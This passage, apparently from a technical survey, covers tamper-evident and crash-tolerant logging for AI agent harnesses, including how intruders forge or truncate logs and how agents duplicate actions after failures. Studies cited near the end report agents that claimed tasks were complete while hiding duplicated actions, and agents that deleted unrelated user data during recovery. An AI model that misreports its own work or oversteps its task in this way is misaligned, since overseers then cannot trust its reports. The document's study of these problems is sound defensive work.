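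Whoever holds A₀ can compute every later key and forge the entire log, even though the keys change. If the shop keeps A₀, the tags protect it against intruders, but the customer still has to trust the shop. An auditor who needs A₀ to check the log could also use it to alter the log. Ma and Tsudik propose two remedies. In one, the machine computes two tags from different starting keys, and the auditor receives only one of the keys. The other uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the private key can create.

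### Removing the end of the log

Ma and Tsudik show that the Schneier-Kelsey scheme does not detect truncation of entries that are still on the logging machine. In the five-entry log, the tag on entry 4 covers entries 1 through 4, so it is valid whether or not entry 5 ever existed. The scheme ends each log with a closing record, after which the machine destroys the last key, so a finished log without a closing record is suspicious. But an agent that crashes never writes a closing record, and its log looks unfinished, just like a truncated one.

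One could instead write entries at a fixed rate, so that a reader knows how many to expect. Ma and Tsudik reject this because most systems log events as they happen, at irregular intervals. Their solution is to fold every tag into a single running tag. Nitro does this with an operation called XOR (⊕), which combines two strings of bits in such a way that applying the same string twice cancels it out:

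> Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ MAC(Kᵢ, mᵢ)

The machine keeps only the latest running tag and the current key, so after five entries it holds T₅ but not T₄. An intruder who wants to pass off the first four entries as the whole log needs to recover T₄ by cancelling entry 5's contribution to T₅. This requires K₅, which the machine has already overwritten. The machine must also delete the separate tag for entry 5, because an intruder who had that tag could cancel it out without the key.

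The logging program syslog-ng has a component that uses this method. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes how the component changes its key with each entry, adds sequence numbers and keeps one tag for the whole archive in a separate file.

With a single running tag, one altered entry makes the whole check fail without showing which entry is wrong. *Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures* (Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with combined signatures that tolerate some faulty entries. Nitro instead saves the running tag to disk from time to time. The auditor finds the last saved tag that matches the log and can trust every entry up to that point. Nitro encrypts the saved tags because otherwise an intruder could cut the log back to an old one and present that tag as the final one. Zhao and colleagues show that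 this is possible in an earlier system, KennyLoggings.

Entries can also go missing when a logger is overloaded. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost between 0 and 2.2 percent of its log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31 and 98 percent. Mishra and Sekar's *Sealing the Window* reports that in earlier tamper-evident systems, a single lost record prevents the reader from verifying the records after it, so an overload can look like an attack. Their own system, WinSeal, ties each key to the entry's sequence number, so the reader can check entry 5 even if entry 4 is missing. A harness that logs a few tool calls a second is unlikely to be overloaded, but monitoring software that records every system call on the agent's machine might well be.

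### Merkle trees and anchoring

The shop may want to show the customer's bank one refund record without handing over the rest of the log. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The logger takes the fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains, called the root. For four entries with fingerprints h₁ to h₄:

> M = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

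To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log with root M, the shop sends entry 3, the fingerprint h₄ and the combined fingerprint H(h₁, h₂) to the bank. The bank computes the root from these and compares it with M. Each extra fingerprint doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log of 1,024 entries needs only ten fingerprints.

*Agent Flight Recorder* groups entries into batches called epochs, builds a tree for each epoch t, and links the roots Mₜ in a chain of their own:

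> Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next one refers to a missing root. But the shop could still rebuild everything from the beginning, with new entries, trees and links, and the bank would have no way to tell.

Anchoring prevents this. At the end of each epoch, the shop gives Rₜ to an outside party. Any log the shop later produces for that period must lead to the same Rₜ, and the shop can't find a different log that does. Anchoring also exposes forks, because the bank's and the insurer's versions have different roots and at most one of them matches the anchor.

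Bindschaedler and colleagues put their anchors on a public blockchain. If a recorder publishes two anchors for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. They acknowledge that many organisations don't need a blockchain. Write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be cheaper for parties who have agreed in advance on whom to trust. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a version in which two logging machines exchange their latest chain values and each records the other's, so that anyone who rewrites one log also has to rewrite the other.

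An anchor proves only that the shop committed to some log. If the shop later loses or destroys the entries, the bank has a 32-byte fingerprint and nothing to compare it with. The newest entries also have no anchor yet. With 100 entries to an epoch, up to 99 of them have no fingerprint outside the shop, and after a crash these will usually include the pending records. More frequent anchors reduce the number of unanchored entries but add overhead.

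### How a crash can hide a deletion

Running tags detect truncation only if the tag itself survives. *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) showed that this dependence is a serious weakness in earlier forward-integrity schemes. In the paper's model, an adversary removes log entries and then crashes the machine. The log is then in the same state as it would be after a real crash, such as a power failure, so an investigator can't tell that anyone removed entries.

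*Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) explains how an innocent crash can erase a stored value such as a key. To update the value, the machine writes the new one and deletes the old one, but the operating system may do these in either order. If the machine crashes after the deletion and before the write, both values are lost. An investigator must therefore expect some honest machines to come back from a crash with their last log entries missing and no valid key. Rejecting these logs would mean accusing innocent operators of tampering after an ordinary power cut, but any rule that accepts them will also accept a log from which an adversary removed the same entries and key.

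The problem probably affects Nitro as well, although its formal security definition doesn't model crashes. With its designers' settings, a signed entry can wait in memory for about a second before reaching the program that writes it to disk. The running tag is also kept in memory. The security proof assumes that the auditor receives a final tag, but after a power cut that tag may not exist, and the last tag saved to disk covers only the entries before it.

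Blass and Noubir's solution, SLiC, hides which entries are the newest. It encrypts each entry and writes it to a pseudo-random position in the file, moving whatever was there to the end. The file starts out with dummy entries so that the first real ones are hidden too. An adversary who wants to remove the last ten minutes can't tell which entries those are, so they can only delete at random. The investigator knows the secret starting value and can recompute where every entry should be. They can then tell a real crash, which loses the newest entries, from tampering, which removes entries at random from the whole history.

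SLiC makes the log hard to search. Avizheh and colleagues point out that a reader must decrypt the whole file and put it back in order before searching for a word. A restarted agent would have to do the same to find its pending records.

*Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) describes a method meant to recover lost entries as well as detect the loss. It combines each entry into several cells of a table, typically five, so a reader can rebuild entries if a crash or an adversary has damaged a limited number of cells. The method can't recover an entry that was only in memory when the power failed.

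### An adversary who watches the log grow

In SLiC's security model, the adversary sees the log file only once, at the moment of the attack. Avizheh and colleagues consider an insider who can read the file after every new entry, and SLiC is not secure against this adversary. The system really produced each earlier state of the file, so if the insider restores one and the keys are missing, it looks to the investigator like an old log after a normal crash. They call this attack rewinding.

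The paper then proves more generally that no scheme can distinguish a rewound log from a crashed one if the investigator can't trust any key information after a crash. Security against this adversary therefore requires a small amount of protected memory, such as a trusted hardware module, that the adversary cannot read while the system is running normally. The adversary may still read and change this memory after taking over the machine. Existing schemes would fail even with such a memory, because the adversary could erase the key from it and blame the crash.

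Their own scheme uses two keys to make that excuse implausible. One key changes with every entry, so a crash could easily interrupt an update. The other, slower key changes at random entries, on average once in every m, so a crash rarely interrupts one of its updates. If a crash during an update destroys a key with probability α, an accidental crash destroys both keys with probability α²/m. If the slow key is missing, the investigator can reasonably conclude that someone removed it. If it is present, the investigator can use it to estimate roughly how long the log was, since only one or a few values of the slow key are possible for a log of a given length.

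The choice of m involves a trade-off. A large m makes it less likely that an innocent crash destroys the slow key, but it also means that the key stays the same over a longer stretch of the log, and an adversary can cut the log back within that stretch without a mismatch. Let cs be the largest number of entries that an ordinary crash can destroy. If an adversary removes cs + ℓ entries and leaves the slow key alone, the paper bounds the probability of escaping detection by:

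> P = (1 − 1/m)^ℓ × 1 / (⌊cs/m⌋ + 1)

Avizheh and colleagues set both m and cs to 2¹⁴ (16,384) in their tests. With these settings, an adversary who removes about the newest 33,000 entries has up to an 18 percent chance of escaping detection, while one who removes 180,000 has about a 0.002 percent chance. The scheme is thus very good at detecting long rewinds but much weaker near the end of the log. The researchers suggest adding more slow keys, which would allow a smaller m without making it likely that a crash destroys all of them.

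The two-key scheme leaves the entries readable and in order. On a desktop computer, it took about 40 seconds to log a little over a million events, compared with 95 seconds for SLiC and two seconds for a plain file. That is roughly 26,000 entries a second, far more than an agent's tool calls would need. For most organisations, the protected memory would probably be a bigger obstacle than speed.

### How many entries a crash can excuse

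Even with the two-key scheme, an investigator can't treat every missing entry as suspicious. Blass and Noubir introduced the term "expendable set" for the entries that an ordinary crash could have damaged or destroyed. Under Avizheh and colleagues' rule, this set runs from entry n′ − cs + 1 to entry n′ + cs, where n′ is the number of the last entry in the surviving file and cs is the number of entries the machine's caches can hold.

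The set extends in both directions because the investigator doesn't know what was in the cache when the machine crashed. Up to cs entries after n′ may have existed only in memory, or the machine may have been partway through writing up to cs entries before n′. In the paper's example, the cache holds four entries and the file ends at entry 11. Entries 8 to 11 may be damaged, and entries 12 to 15 may have existed and been lost. The crash could therefore explain a gap anywhere between 8 and 15, but it could not explain a missing entry 7, which would be evidence of tampering.

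Real caches are much larger. The paper reports a measured maximum of 500 events a second on one machine and assumes that data can wait 30 seconds in memory before the operating system writes it to disk. This gives a cs of 15,000 and an expendable set of about 30,000 entries around the end of the log, which the investigator can't rely on being present. At the maximum rate, those entries cover a minute of activity.

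An agent produces fewer entries, but each may matter more. Suppose the complaint agent makes one refund a second and writes two records for each, and the operating system again leaves data in memory for up to 30 seconds. Then cs is 60, and a crash could erase the records of up to 30 refunds from the end of the log without any tampering. An adversary who deleted those records and crashed the machine would leave the same log.

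### What this means for an agent's log

The research on crash attacks is about logs in general, so applying it to agents is an inference. Pending records are nearly always near the end of the log, because a crash interrupts the most recent actions. They are therefore the records an investigator most needs after a crash, and also the ones whose loss is easiest to blame on the crash.

The size of the expendable set depends on how long entries wait in memory, which the harness can control. If the harness makes one call at a time and follows the six steps described earlier, at most two entries are waiting at any moment, and the expendable set shrinks to four.

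Waiting for the flush before sending a request helps even more than the smaller number, because an ordinary crash then can't erase the write-ahead record of a request already sent. Suppose the shop's log ends at record 730, but the payment service has a refund with the idempotency key rf-6120-1, which should be in record 731. A crash doesn't explain this, so either the request bypassed the recorder, the disk lost data it had confirmed as written, or someone removed the record. If the shop flushed its log only every 30 seconds, a crash could explain the same discrepancy.

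The counterparty log can therefore reveal truncation as well as show the outcome of a pending action. This works only if the counterparty keeps honest records and can tell the agent's requests from others. It fails for actions that leave no trace outside the agent's machine, such as reading a local file.

Flushing protects a record from accidents but not from an intruder who controls the disk. To guard against an intruder, the harness needs to copy each record to tamper-resistant storage on another machine. Schneier and Kelsey say that if a logging machine always has a fast and reliable channel to a trusted machine, it should send each entry there as the entry is created. Their key scheme is for machines without such a channel.

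The sooner entries are copied off the machine, the fewer an intruder can delete. *HardLog*, which describes a dedicated audit device, reports that existing audit systems protect their entries in batches, for example after tens of seconds, because protecting each one immediately would slow the machine too much. Mishra and Sekar tested available attacks on three recent Linux vulnerabilities and found that all of them gained full control within 15 milliseconds. WinSeal sends entries to a remote server within 0.7 to 5 milliseconds on average, with a peak below 10. An intruder can still delete any entries not yet sent, so Mishra and Sekar recommend adding cryptographic tags on valuable machines and those with unreliable network connections.

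WinSeal records system calls, and a busy server makes too many for it to hold up each one until the remote server confirms receipt of the record. An agent's harness can usually wait for this confirmation before each action. In the 400-dollar example, the payment service took 414 milliseconds to reply, so waiting another five for the remote log to confirm the record would add about one percent. But a network failure between the harness and the remote log would then also stop the agent, unless the shop allows it to continue with only a local record.

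### Entries written after a takeover

None of these methods makes the log reliable once an intruder has full control of the machine that writes it. In Schneier and Kelsey's words, the machine "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". Bindschaedler and colleagues stated the same limit for agents in 2026. Avizheh and colleagues leave false new entries out of their security definition because an intruder who has the current keys can always add them.

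Such an intruder could create a write-ahead record, including a manager's approval number, for a refund that no agent requested. The record would have a valid tag and a correct link to the previous entry, and the next anchor would cover it, proving that the false record existed by a certain time. The intruder could also send a real refund and write no record. Ma and Tsudik mention schemes that refresh the logging machine's keys using a remote server or trusted hardware. This can limit how long a stolen key is useful, but a machine still under the intruder's control will sign false entries with the new keys too.

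An investigator therefore has to establish when the takeover happened, and the log may not show it. If other evidence places it between 09:00 and 10:10, the tags protect the entries written before 09:00. The investigator must confirm every entry from 09:00 on, including the record of the 400-dollar refund at 10:15, with the payment service or another source that the intruder did not control.

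## Experiments that interrupt storage and agents on purpose

The case for logging before acting has so far rested on arguments and proofs. Researchers can also test it by fault injection, forcing a failure at a chosen point and checking what survives. For the 400-dollar refund, a tester could run the complaint agent against a simulated payment service, kill the harness just after the service issues the refund, restart it, and compare the shop's log with the service's own list of refunds. The tester needs the service's list because the log alone can't reveal a refund it failed to record. The tester can then repeat the test at each of the other crash points in the earlier table.

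Some of these experiments interrupt the disk and others interrupt the agent. The disk experiments come first because a pending record is reliable only if it was successfully flushed to disk.

### What a crash can leave on disk

Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, built two testing tools, the first of which, BOB, tests file systems. It collects the blocks a file system sends to the disk, writes only some of them or reorders them within the permitted limits, and inspects the result as if the machine had crashed at that moment. The team tested six Linux file systems in 16 configurations. In all 16, a crash could cut short an append longer than one block. In some, the file's recorded length could grow before the data arrived, which left garbage at the end of the file. Either failure could affect the last record in an agent's log.

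The second tool, ALICE, tests applications. It records a program's calls to the file system, works out which disk states a crash could leave, and runs a checking script on each. In one example, a program stores a value in a small database, flushes it, and prints "Done". The script checks that the value is in the database if "Done" has appeared on the screen. Printing "Done" corresponds to the agent sending its refund request, because a crash can't undo either one after someone outside the system has received it.

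Pillai and colleagues ran ALICE on 11 programs, including PostgreSQL, SQLite and Git, and found 60 places where correct recovery depended on behaviour that not every file system provides. Seven of the 11 could lose data that users would probably expect to be safe, often because the program had not flushed a directory. By default, ALICE models a file system with very few guarantees, and only about half of the 60 problems could occur on the file systems then in use. The programs have changed since 2014, so the kinds of mistake are now more useful than the count.

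Two mistakes in LevelDB, a widely used key-value store, are especially relevant to logs. A crash could leave garbage at the end of its log, and the recovery code mishandled it even with checksums turned on. Users got an error when they asked for an entry that should not have existed. LevelDB also didn't flush the directory after creating certain data files, so a crash could make a whole file vanish.

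### Flushes that fail

A disk can also report an error during a flush. In *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020) placed a small module between the file system and the disk to reject one chosen write and let all others through. They tested the Linux file systems ext4, XFS and Btrfs. One of their workloads, which closely resembles an agent's log, appends four kilobytes to a file, flushes, waits 40 seconds and repeats.

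In ext4's "ordered" mode, a rejected write had these consequences:

1. The program appends a record, which the system holds in memory and marks as unsaved.
2. The program calls the flush. The disk rejects the data, and the flush returns an error.
3. The file system marks the copy in memory as saved anyway.
4. If the program flushes again, the system finds nothing left to write, so the call succeeds.
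5. The file system records the file's new length, and the next record goes after the missing one.

A program that reads the log back will find the missing record in memory until the system drops that copy. After a reboot, it will find whatever the disk previously held in that place. All three file systems marked the failed data as saved, although Btrfs restored the older contents in memory. In another ext4 mode, some errors appeared only at the next flush.

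PostgreSQL had misused the flush in this way for 20 years. When a flush of its data files failed, it tried again, treated the second call's success as proof that the data had been saved, and deleted the log entries it could have used to repair the files. After a user reported corrupted data, the developers changed PostgreSQL to crash on a failed flush and rebuild its data from the log. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* page notes that MySQL and MongoDB made similar changes. Rebello and colleagues found that none of the five applications they tested, including the corrected PostgreSQL, handled every failure correctly. Redis did not check whether the flush had succeeded.

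A message in the PostgreSQL developers' thread *Postgres, fsync, and OSs (specifically linux)* explains that the operating system does not keep data it failed to write because lower layers have usually retried several times before they report an error, so another attempt is unlikely to help. Keeping all the unsaved data could also let a single broken disk use up the machine's memory.

More recent work shows that programs still can't assume much after a flush fails. *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can’t fail, and what happens when it does* (Norris, 2024) describes how a flush on OpenZFS waited, possibly forever, when the storage failed, and the changes that would let it return an error instead. *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (Despair Labs, 2025) argues that a successful flush guarantees only the data written through the same open file handle, and that the state of the data after an error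 is undefined.

These failures can explain why an investigator finds a refund at the payment service but no record of it in the shop's log. One innocent explanation given earlier was that the disk had lost data it had confirmed as written. A harness that retries a failed flush and then sends the request can cause the same discrepancy.

### Rules for an agent's log file

None of these experiments used an agent's log, but they suggest some rules for a harness that writes its own log file:

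- Store a length and a checksum with each record, and decide in advance what a reader should do when a checksum fails. If the damaged record is the last one and the harness always waits for the flush, it never sent the request. If valid records follow the damaged one, a flush may have failed while the harness carried on, so the request may have gone out.
- After creating a new log file, flush its directory before sending the first request. If a shop starts a new file every midnight and skips this step, a crash soon afterwards could erase the whole file.
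- Treat a failed flush as a failed write, and hold the request back. The harness should not flush again or read the file back as a check, because both can succeed when the record isn't on disk.
- Treat a flush that has not returned as one that has not succeeded, even if the harness gives up waiting.
- Write and flush through the same open file.

PostgreSQL can rebuild its data files from its log, but when the agent's log fails, the harness has only the copy of the record in memory. It can write that record to a new file, preferably on another disk, and flush that file instead. The original record may still appear on the first disk later, so both copies should have the same record number.

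The damaged record in the middle of a file also breaks the hash chain described earlier, just as a deliberate edit would. A harness that survives the error should therefore record the failed flush in the new file, so that an investigator can explain the break.

A harness can leave much of this work to a database if someone checks the settings. Pillai and colleagues learned only from SQLite's developers that its default mode at the time did not guarantee that a completed transaction would survive a crash.

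### Xu's experiment: no duplicates, but no answer either

A record that survives is useful only if the restarted harness handles it correctly. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this with an experimental agent runtime. Xu wrote 24 cases and collected 96 responses from two language models. Every trial replayed one of these responses, so no model ran during the tests and each version of the runtime received the same requests.

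The outside system was a small database that Xu controlled. It accepted three operations: adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case from one state to another. A separate store recorded every change the database made. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. On each platform, 4,000 trials had no faults. The rest included ten kinds of fault, such as crashes before and after the change, lost replies, repeated requests and tampering with the evidence.

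Xu compared four versions of the runtime, B0 to B3, and three ablations, A1 to A3, that each lacked part of B3.

| Version | What it does |
|---|---|
| B0 | Sends every request, even without valid authority, and keeps no durable record of actions |
| B1 | Refuses requests without valid authority, but keeps no durable record of actions |
| B2 | Adds a durable record of authorisations and an ordinary log to B1 |
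| B3 | Records each action before sending it, attaches a key that the database recognises, asks the database what happened after a crash, and seals its evidence against tampering |
| A1 | B3 without the record before sending, the completion record and the runtime's own check for repeats |
| A2 | B3 without asking the database after a crash |
| A3 | B3 without sealed evidence and the check of the whole history |

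The counts below were the same on both operating systems. The totals differ because each comparison covers only the relevant faults and the trials with a known result.

| What Xu counted | Compared with B3 | B3 | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action took effect more than once | B0, B1 and B2, each | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 |
| Action took effect more than once | A1 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Action took effect, but the runtime had no completion record | A1 | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 |
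| Runtime recovered without help | A1 | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Action took effect more than once | A2 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Outcome still unknown after a crash that followed the effect | A2 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Runtime detected tampering | A3 | 89 of 89 | 0 of 89 |

The A1 and A2 rows show that a system can prevent duplicates without recording the outcome. Both versions kept the key, so the database could recognise a repeated request, and neither caused a duplicate. In the refund example, the customer would have received 400 dollars exactly once in both cases. The shop would have had no completion record for the payment with A1, and an unresolved pending record with A2 because the system never queried the payment service.

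Some of these results follow almost directly from the design. A1 lacks the code that writes completion records, so those records were missing. A2 can't determine the outcome of an interrupted request without querying for it, as the two generals problem illustrates. The experiment is still a useful check that real code behaves this way when its process dies, but the result of 170 out of 170 isn't surprising. A1 also removes several parts at once, so the trials can't show which of them mattered.

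Xu couldn't confirm that the lost and delayed replies in the original trials had occurred, and excluded them. A supplementary test with verified faults, designed after the first results were in, had a similar outcome. B0, B1 and B2 each repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and B3 in none. All the repeats involved alerts and tickets. The database accepted a change to a case only if the case was still in the expected state, and refused the second attempt, so a service can make some repeats harmless with a condition instead of a key.

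The full runtime was much slower than B0, completing about 42 operations a second on Linux compared with 319, and 3 on Windows compared with 21. Refusing unauthorised requests did not measurably reduce speed, since B1 was as fast as B0. When Xu made the runtime's evidence writes fail, B3 left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. B3 saved this evidence after the database had acted, so refusing to mark an action complete could not prevent the change to the database.

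The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Xu built the runtime, the database and the scoring, and has not released the data or code. The thousands of trials reuse 24 cases, so they are far from independent. The Windows and Linux runs used the same inputs and are not separate replications. The injected faults included killed processes but not power cuts, so the trials did not test whether flushed data would survive a power cut.

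### A ticket request that times out

Li's simulated services, introduced earlier, show how keys and reconciliation work together. In one of Li's tasks, an agent has to open an incident ticket and alert the engineer on call. Suppose the ticket service doesn't answer in time. The agent looks at the list of recent tickets and opens another if it finds none. The result depends on what happened to the first request:

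- The request never arrived. The agent finds no ticket and opens one, which is correct.
- The service created the ticket, but its reply got lost. The agent finds the ticket and stops, which is also correct.
- The request is still on its way and takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The agent finds no ticket and opens one, and the company ends up with two.

Looking at the list is a form of reconciliation, and in the third case it runs into the problem with late requests described earlier.

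In another version of the test, Li lets the ticket service accept idempotency keys. The agent attaches the same key, such as inc-2041-1, to its first request and to the retry. Whichever request arrives first creates the ticket. The service stores the result with the key and returns it in answer to the other request. In all three cases, the company gets one ticket and the agent learns the ticket number. The key also prevents a duplicate ticket if the network delivers one request twice, provided that the agent attached the key from the start.

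A key protects against a repeated action only if the service enforces it and the repeated request has the same key and details. Services may also delete old keys. Under the rules Liu and colleagues wrote for RetryBench, the service keeps each key for 24 hours. If a harness finds a pending record older than the service's limit, it should not assume that repeating the request is safe.

The key must also survive the crash, so it belongs in the write-ahead record. A restarted agent that has lost the key has to generate a new one, and the service will treat the repeated request as new. After a restart, some part of the harness must still find the pending record, look up or repeat the request, and log the response. Xu's A2 had both a record and a key but lacked this recovery step.

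### How often agents repeat an action

Li ran nine models through 25,930 episodes and compared each result with a ledger of what the services had done. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of episodes, because they nearly always checked before trying again. The two weaker models in the pooled results duplicated it in 18 percent. But the same six models duplicated the action in 56 percent of episodes when the request was late, and in 74 percent when the network delivered the request twice.

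Offering a key on every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 percent. The agents attached keys in 98 percent of episodes without further instruction. Agents resent 432 late requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. Of the 56 resent requests whose first attempt had no key, 68 percent produced a duplicate, as did both requests that agents resent with a different key.

Waiting before the lookup worked well only when the delay was short and known. When requests were always 90 seconds late, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got the correct result in 99 percent of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour raised success to only 84 percent. A harness that attached keys automatically succeeded in 94 percent of episodes and took far less time.

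A lookup that can miss recent actions may even do harm. Among actions without keys, the strong models duplicated 28 to 31 percent of those they could look up, but only 13 percent of those they couldn't. They took an empty lookup result to mean that the action hadn't happened, whereas without a lookup they usually asked a human operator, who in Li's simulation always knew whether it had.

In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain. An investigator would do better to search the log for two write-ahead records that describe the same action with different keys, or without any key, than to rely on the agent's report. This search won't catch every duplicate, because a library beneath the recorder may repeat requests without adding records to the log. In Li's test, such automatic retries reduced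 the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent.

Li's study is a preprint that used simulated services, and its tasks told agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent for the faults that a lookup could settle. Agents with ordinary instructions may therefore do worse than those in the main results.

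### Who should choose the key

Liu and colleagues studied a single decision in RetryBench. The model has to choose what to do after a request to a software-development service has timed out and a lookup has found nothing. The lookup may be out of date, so there are three possible explanations. The table shows how many times the action ends up happening.

| Choice | Request failed for good | Request still on its way | Done, but not yet visible |
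|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Once | Once | Once |
| Retry with another key or none | Once | Twice | Twice |
| Don't retry | Never | Once | Once |

The prompt included the service's rules and the original key, so the first choice was always available. In some trials it also included a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of three OpenAI models in this test, made the safe choice in 39 of 40 trials when the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Further wordings produced a similar gap, with safe choices in 113 of 120 trials against 27 of 120. The other two models, Sol and Terra, made the safe choice in all 40 trials with each of the original wordings.

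A retry can be a mistake under RetryBench's standard for justified retries, described earlier, even if it turns out well. With the "Candidate recovery key" label, Luna retried with the invalid key in 11 of the 40 trials. Those retries would have been harmless if the first request had failed permanently. An auditor who looks only for duplicates would miss a reckless retry that happened to succeed, but a log with the key and the lookup result could reveal it. The trials used four invented tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur in practice.

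In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) also had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, label each operation with a key so that a wrapper could recognise repeats. Over 17 episodes, the keys didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated operations new keys. The paper also cites Rubicon, a crash study in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

Li's stronger agents changed a key only twice, so the studies disagree about how often models lose track of keys. The difference may come from the models, or from Trofimov and Novikov's agent rewriting whole blocks of code. But all three results support having the harness create one key for each intended action, save it in the write-ahead record, and replace any other key that the model supplies on a retry. Li recommends something very similar.

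The harness must then recognise that a new call repeats an old one. Trofimov and Novikov examined whether it could do this by comparing the contents of the calls. This would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strict the comparison was. But in 30 episodes it would also have matched writes that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it. In the shop's case, two identical 20-dollar refunds on one order could be an error or two separate decisions. A retry should therefore refer explicitly to the pending record it continues.

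### Harm that is not a repeat

Trofimov and Novikov's main study used recorded runs from AppWorld and injected no faults. AppWorld is a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents write short programs to shop, send messages and make payments. If a program fails at its third step, the first two steps have already taken effect. The agent sees an error, rewrites the program and runs it again. In 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 failed programs with at least one write before the failure. In about 70 percent of these cases, the agent issued the earlier writes again.

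The researchers replayed a sample of 200 failures and compared the apps' databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed that part of the program had taken effect in 145 cases and could judge the outcome in 143. In 30 of these, the agent's recovery caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate the rate of lasting harm at 24.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 15.6 to 34.4.

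Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an earlier action. Four deleted data unrelated to the task, and six made a wrong new change. In some of these ten, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run, or ordered a product nobody had asked for. An idempotency key offers little protection against such an action, because the service has no earlier request to match it with.

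A simple rule that searched for repeated calls found 75 percent of the duplications in the wider sample, but only 41 percent of all harm. A log with the exact arguments of every call would include the wrong order, but an investigator would have to compare that order with the user's instructions to see that it was wrong.

These rates come from one simulated benchmark, and nearly all the confirmed cases involve its shopping app. One configuration of gpt-oss-20b accounts for 77 of the 143. Language models did most of the labelling, although an author reviewed every harmful case. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often current agents cause harm, but the cases show that ordinary programming errors can leave actions half finished without any crash or lost reply.

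The study also shows the value of recording outcomes. The original runs had recorded the agents' earlier calls without the replies, so the researchers had to run each episode again to find out which calls had succeeded. They could reproduce 179 of the 200 episodes closely enough to use. The reruns were possible only because the apps were simulated. Real refunds can't be repeated to recover missing replies, so a harness should log an intent and an outcome for each outside call within a program, not just one pair for the whole program.

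## Working systems that log agent actions, and what was measured

LogAct and Agent Flight Recorder, both introduced earlier, are working prototypes whose developers measured their performance. LogAct's designers were mainly concerned with crashes and unsafe actions, while Agent Flight Recorder's designers were mainly concerned with log tampering. These priorities affect when each system writes a record, who may write it, and what the tests measured.

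### When each system writes its record

LogAct divides the agent loop among four components. The Driver queries the model and appends the action it proposes, called an intention. One or more Voters read the intention and append votes on whether it is safe. The Decider counts the votes and appends a commit or an abort. The Executor waits for a commit, carries out the action and appends the result, which starts the next round. For the 400-dollar refund on order 6120, the log might look like this (the format is invented, but the entry types are LogAct's):

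```
40  INFERENCE OUTPUT  "The item arrived broken. I will refund it."
41  INTENTION         payments.refund  order=6120  amount=400.00
42  VOTE              on=41  voter=rules  approve
43  COMMIT            of=41
44  RESULT            of=41  succeeded  refund=R-31877
```

Entry 41 is the write-ahead record, and entry 43 works much like the "sending now" marker described earlier. The Executor acts only on commits, so if the log ends at entry 41 or 42, the refund was not sent. If it ends at entry 43, the refund may or may not have been sent.

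Agent Flight Recorder instead stores one event per action, with eight fields:

| Field | What it would contain for the refund |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the refund, their verdicts and their version |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what the approver saw on the screen |
| Execution | The exact call that went to the payment tool |
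| Effects | The reply, the error or the change in data |
| Context provenance | Fingerprints of the documents the agent had read, and whether it was working on live or test systems |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the refund, if any, and what authority it passed on |

The schema records intent and execution in separate fields, so an investigator could spot a call that changed between the model and the tool. It leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that reasoning text varies between models and versions, and that some providers may forbid customers from logging it.

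The effects field causes a problem after a crash. The recorder can't write a complete event until the payment service has replied, because the reply is one of the eight fields. It also can't write the event early and add the reply later, because the hash chain would make the addition look like tampering.

The recorder appears to write an event when a call returns, because the paper describes a single writer that puts simultaneous "tool completions" in order, though it doesn't give the exact timing. If so, a crash while the refund request is in transit leaves no event for the refund, as with any log written after the action. The log might still show that a manager approved the refund, because the recorder treats an approval decision as a separate action.

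Splitting each event into a write-ahead record and an outcome record would solve this. The chain already accepts any number of events, so the main drawback would be extra storage.

### Who may write which entries

LogAct's log checks who is writing. Each component has permission to append only certain types of entry:

| Entry type | Who may append it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail (messages to the agent) | Outside users and other agents | Driver |
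| Inference output | Driver | Driver, and Voters if they need it |
| Intention | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, and other Voters if they need it |
| Commit | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | Decider | Driver |
| Result | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Administrators | All components |

The Executor runs code that a language model wrote, which makes it the component most likely to be taken over. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider what happens if the Voters mistakenly approve a harmful action. In the most common case, the action damages an outside system but does not harm LogAct itself, and the log still matches what happened.

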